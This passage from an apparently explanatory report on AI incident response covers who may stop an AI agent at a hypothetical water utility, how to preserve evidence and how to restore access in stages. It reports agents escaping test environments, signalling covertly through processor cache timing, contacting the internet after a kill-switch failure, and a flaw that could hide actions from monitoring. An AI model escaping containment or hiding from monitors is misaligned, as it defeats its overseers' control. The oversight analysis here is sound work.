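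When a developer may not be able to reach every copy of an AI system, the dependable place to stop an agent is the equipment it is trying to control. The operators of that equipment should therefore have the first authority to stop the system, and the law should require them to be able to do so. Public authorities should be able to order a stop when an operator refuses or when the danger extends beyond one operator. Ordering a model developer to shut a system down should be the last resort, because it affects the most people and may miss the copies causing the danger.

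### An allocation for the water company

The water company could agree on the following powers with its regulator and supplier. The time limits are assumptions, and the regulator's and government's powers would need a legal basis.

| Who | What they may order | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any operator on shift | Isolation of the agent from one plant or all | A sign on the company's list of triggers appears | No manager's approval needed |
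| The senior person who owns the risk | Shutdown of the agent | The operators have isolated it and started the fallback | Must keep the agent's memory and logs for investigators |
| Model supplier | Suspension of the company's account | It finds a serious fault or misuse, or the law requires it | Must warn the control room first, unless the law forbids it |
| Water regulator | Restriction or isolation of the agent | The company fails to act, or the same fault appears at other utilities | Written reasons within a day; expires after 72 hours unless renewed |
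| National government | Suspension of the model for named users or uses | Serious and imminent harm threatens several operators | Must consult sector regulators about fallbacks; expires after 7 days unless renewed; a court can review it |

Any one of these parties can stop the agent without the others' agreement, because a needless stop does little harm as long as the fallback works. None of them can force the company to keep the agent running.

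The regulator should order a shutdown by phoning the control room, where an operator should verify the call before isolating the agent. The regulator should not have its own remote switch, because the switch would give attackers another target and the regulator cannot tell from its office whether the pumps are ready for the fallback. If the fallback is out of service, the operator may restrict the agent first and tell the regulator how long the repair will take. A company that refuses an order without such a reason should face a penalty for each day of delay.

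The water company should prepare most for a shutdown by the supplier, because it cannot veto one. The contract should require notice before planned withdrawals, but a government order may leave no time for it. The company should plan enough shifts to run the fallback for three weeks, since Fable 5's customers lost access to the model for more than 18 days.

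## Investigating and restarting after a stop

After an AI system stops, its operator has to find out what happened and decide what the system may do again. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed fully sets out what an operator must preserve or when operation may resume. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to service in stages, based on evidence, but Perez finds that existing provisions on stopping AI barely address this kind of return.

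The night shift at the water company isolated the company's AI agent after the agent's account changed an alarm limit at plant B. Suppose the change raised the limit from 1.5 to 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre. This happened before the redesign, so the agent still had its administrator rights and permanent password.

### Preserving evidence and restoring settings

The company must first confirm that the agent is no longer affecting the water system. Engineers check the controllers' own records for commands sent from the agent's account after the stop. They keep checking for 24 hours, in case the agent scheduled something for the next day. Water treated before the stop may still be reaching customers half a day later, so technicians sample the tanks and the most distant taps as well as the plant outlets.

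Before anyone repairs the agent's server, investigators copy the agent's saved memory, its instructions, everything it had recently read, its messages to sub-agents and its list of permissions. They cannot copy the model, because it runs on the supplier's computers, but they can record its exact version and ask the supplier to keep that version available, along with its log of requests and outputs. If the supplier replaces the model, any attempt to reproduce the fault will test a different system. The contract should require the supplier to keep the version and the log for a fixed period, such as 90 days.

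According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them, even by accident. This storage has to be in place before an incident. At the water company, the agent's account could delete logs on the level 3 server, so a clean log there proves very little. The investigators have to rely on records from the controllers, the firewall and the supplier.

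Engineers then compare all 600 settings with a protected copy. A recent copy may already include unexplained changes. Suppose last night's copy differs from the present settings only in the alarm limit, but a month-old copy differs in nine places. Work orders explain seven of these. The other two are the alarm limit and a pump setting at plant C that somebody using the agent's account changed 19 days ago. Restoring last night's copy would keep the pump change, so the engineers should restore the month-old copy and re-enter the seven changes they can explain.

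### Checking the agent's own account

If investigators ask the agent what it did, its answer may suggest where to look, but it is not evidence. An LLM can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of the event, and the agent would have no record of what a technician did using its password. An intruder who controls the agent may also control its answer.

The agent's written reasoning has similar limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Records of actions can have gaps too. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

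The water company can use the supplier's log to check independently whether the model issued the command. If the log shows that it did so at the time of the change, investigators should look for a planted instruction in what the agent had just read. If the log shows no such command, somebody or something else used the account, and investigators should check the firewall records and the staff rota.

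Reproducing the fault takes many attempts. CISA and its partners explain that engineers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same input can produce different outputs. If the fault appears in one replay out of 20 on average, a single clean replay is weak evidence that the fault is absent, and investigators would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agencies also warn that recovery takes longer when nobody can explain a model's decisions.

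A company's account of its own AI system also needs checking. Perez notes that the first account of the Hugging Face intrusion described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test goal. Later reports, including one by outside researchers, instead described an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents. In the outside report, METR (2026) says that OpenAI could redact the text but removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A utility's regulator could likewise ask for outside investigators and a statement of what the company withheld.

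### Reporting deadlines

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which the European Commission (2025) lists in draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the official reporting deadlines, and the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises the one for deaths.

| Consequence | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
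| A widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
| A death that the AI system may have caused | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the supplier, or in some cases the operator, must report sooner if it establishes a link between the AI system and the harm. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the AI system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Isolation fits this rule well because it leaves the agent unchanged.

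The change at plant B would probably not count as a serious incident, because it hurt nobody and engineers could reverse it. Even after a real disruption, the two-day deadline might not bind a water company. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft guidelines would have companies covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under their sector's rules. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure don't apply until December 2027, so for now the company should prepare to meet NIS2's 24-hour deadline.

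If a reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company also has an incentive not to look for incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. Its security team had documented the breach 29 days before OpenAI emailed the agency. Because the AI Act counts from awareness, only those 29 days would count, which is still over the general limit of 15. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

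### How other organisations decided to resume

Aviation has the most developed practice. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both, automatic flight software pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return on 18 November 2020, twenty months after the grounding, and issued a directive that listed what each aircraft needed first:

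- new flight software, which compares two sensors
- new display software
- rerouted wiring for the controls in the tail
- revised procedures for the crew
- a test of the sensors
- a flight without passengers to show that the aircraft was ready.

Pilots also needed new training, and the FAA, rather than Boeing, would inspect each newly built aircraft and issue its certificate. Airlines did much of the work and flew the readiness flights, but an inspector could check any aircraft against the list. The list covered only faults that investigators had found. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a newer 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a fault that none of the 2020 conditions addressed.

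OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming the work it paused after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, it also stopped training the latest models it intended to release. New rules required that no single break-in should open a route to the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

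OpenAI later reported that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it set stricter requirements for that run's environment and gathered evidence from smaller runs. It described the required isolation and monitoring in some detail, but it used its own judgement to decide how much evidence of good behaviour was enough and published no threshold.

About three weeks later, part of the new arrangement failed. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to contact a public chatbot on the internet. Tom's Hardware reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless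 they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Whatever priority this alert had, the kill switch's failure is a good reason to test the stop mechanism before restarting.

OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had further safeguards in place and had improved the models' behaviour. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues.

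OpenAI ended the second pause after 11 days, resuming training on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they also communicated with agents they should have been isolated from, in one case by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed these flaws, improved its shutdown system and cut frontier training off from the internet.

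These tests found real ways out, which made them more useful than a statement of confidence. But OpenAI both ran the tests and decided that the results were good enough. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the problems they found in a separate review. OpenAI also has not said what conditions must be met before internet access is restored. Since November, its published process has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision, so its review is apparently optional.

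Anthropic also suspended external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer. The suspension was voluntary, and no regulator set conditions for ending it, whereas the FAA had done so for Boeing. By late September, the company had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Axios.

### Returning access one rung at a time

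The water company can borrow the FAA's list of checkable conditions and OpenAI's practice of restoring one workload at a time. It should return access in the order of the ladder, after moving the agent to the redesigned system. (The periods and numbers below are assumptions.)

| Access returned | Evidence required first | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading plant data | Investigators have copied the evidence; engineers have restored the settings and replaced all credentials; a test command from the agent's server reaches no controller | The control network engineer |
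| Advising | No unsafe proposal when the agent works through the past month's data; if the model caused the incident, 59 replays without a repeat | The operations manager |
| Acting after approval | 14 days of live advice without a dangerous proposal; a passed stop drill | The operations manager and the senior person who owns the risk |
| Acting alone, one plant at a time | 30 more days without a dangerous proposal; new tests of the limits, and of the cut-off where the agent will set chlorine | The senior person who owns the risk and an engineer from outside the project |
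| Administering | No evidence would be enough | Nobody |

The agent gets back only the access that the redesign allows, so an operator still approves each chlorine change at plant B. If the agent proposes something dangerous, it goes back to advising, and if any of the company's triggers for stopping occurs, it is stopped again. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent also goes back to advising and the count of days starts again.

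The two waiting periods provide less evidence of safety than they seem to. After 44 days without a dangerous proposal, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the agent makes fewer than about 25 a year. That doesn't rule out ten a year, the upper end of the earlier risk estimate. The trial can expose an obvious fault, but the case for letting the agent act still rests mainly on external limits on what it can do.

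### Restarting too soon, or never

Running the plants without the agent costs about $40,000 a day, or $1.2 million over 30 days. That cost is not evidence that the agent is safe, though by the second week a manager may argue that the company cannot afford to wait. If the plants struggle without the agent, the company should strengthen the fallback, since it will need it again if the restart goes wrong.

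The opposite mistake is to keep the agent off indefinitely because nobody has found the cause. At plant B, nobody may ever find it, because the password was shared and the logs could be edited. Giving up the agent can be sensible, especially if conventional controls work almost as well, but the company should decide by comparing the agent with those controls, not by leaving the investigation unresolved.

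A written test guards against both mistakes if the company agrees on it before seeing the results. To pass the part about cause, the company must either establish the cause and fix it, or list every cause the evidence allows and show that the new design blocks each one. For example, an engineer tries to change the alarm limit with the old password, with the agent's new key and through a file sent to the gateway. If all three attempts fail, a faulty agent, an intruder or a technician borrowing the account can no longer change the limit by those methods, whichever of them did it before.

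This works because the agent never needed permission to change alarm limits. An unexplained chlorine dose would be harder to handle, since the agent cannot do its job without proposing doses. In that case, the company should let the agent advise but not act until somebody finds the cause.

The company also needs a deadline for a decision, such as 30 days after the stop. On that day, the senior person who owns the risk must sign off on the next rung, retire the agent, or postpone the decision once by naming the missing evidence and setting a later date. On the later date, that person must either sign off or retire the agent. If nobody signs, the agent's access stays as it is, so missing a deadline never restarts it. If the company retires the agent, engineers should revise the pump rules and the dosing table for permanent use, because the company designed this fallback to run only for weeks.
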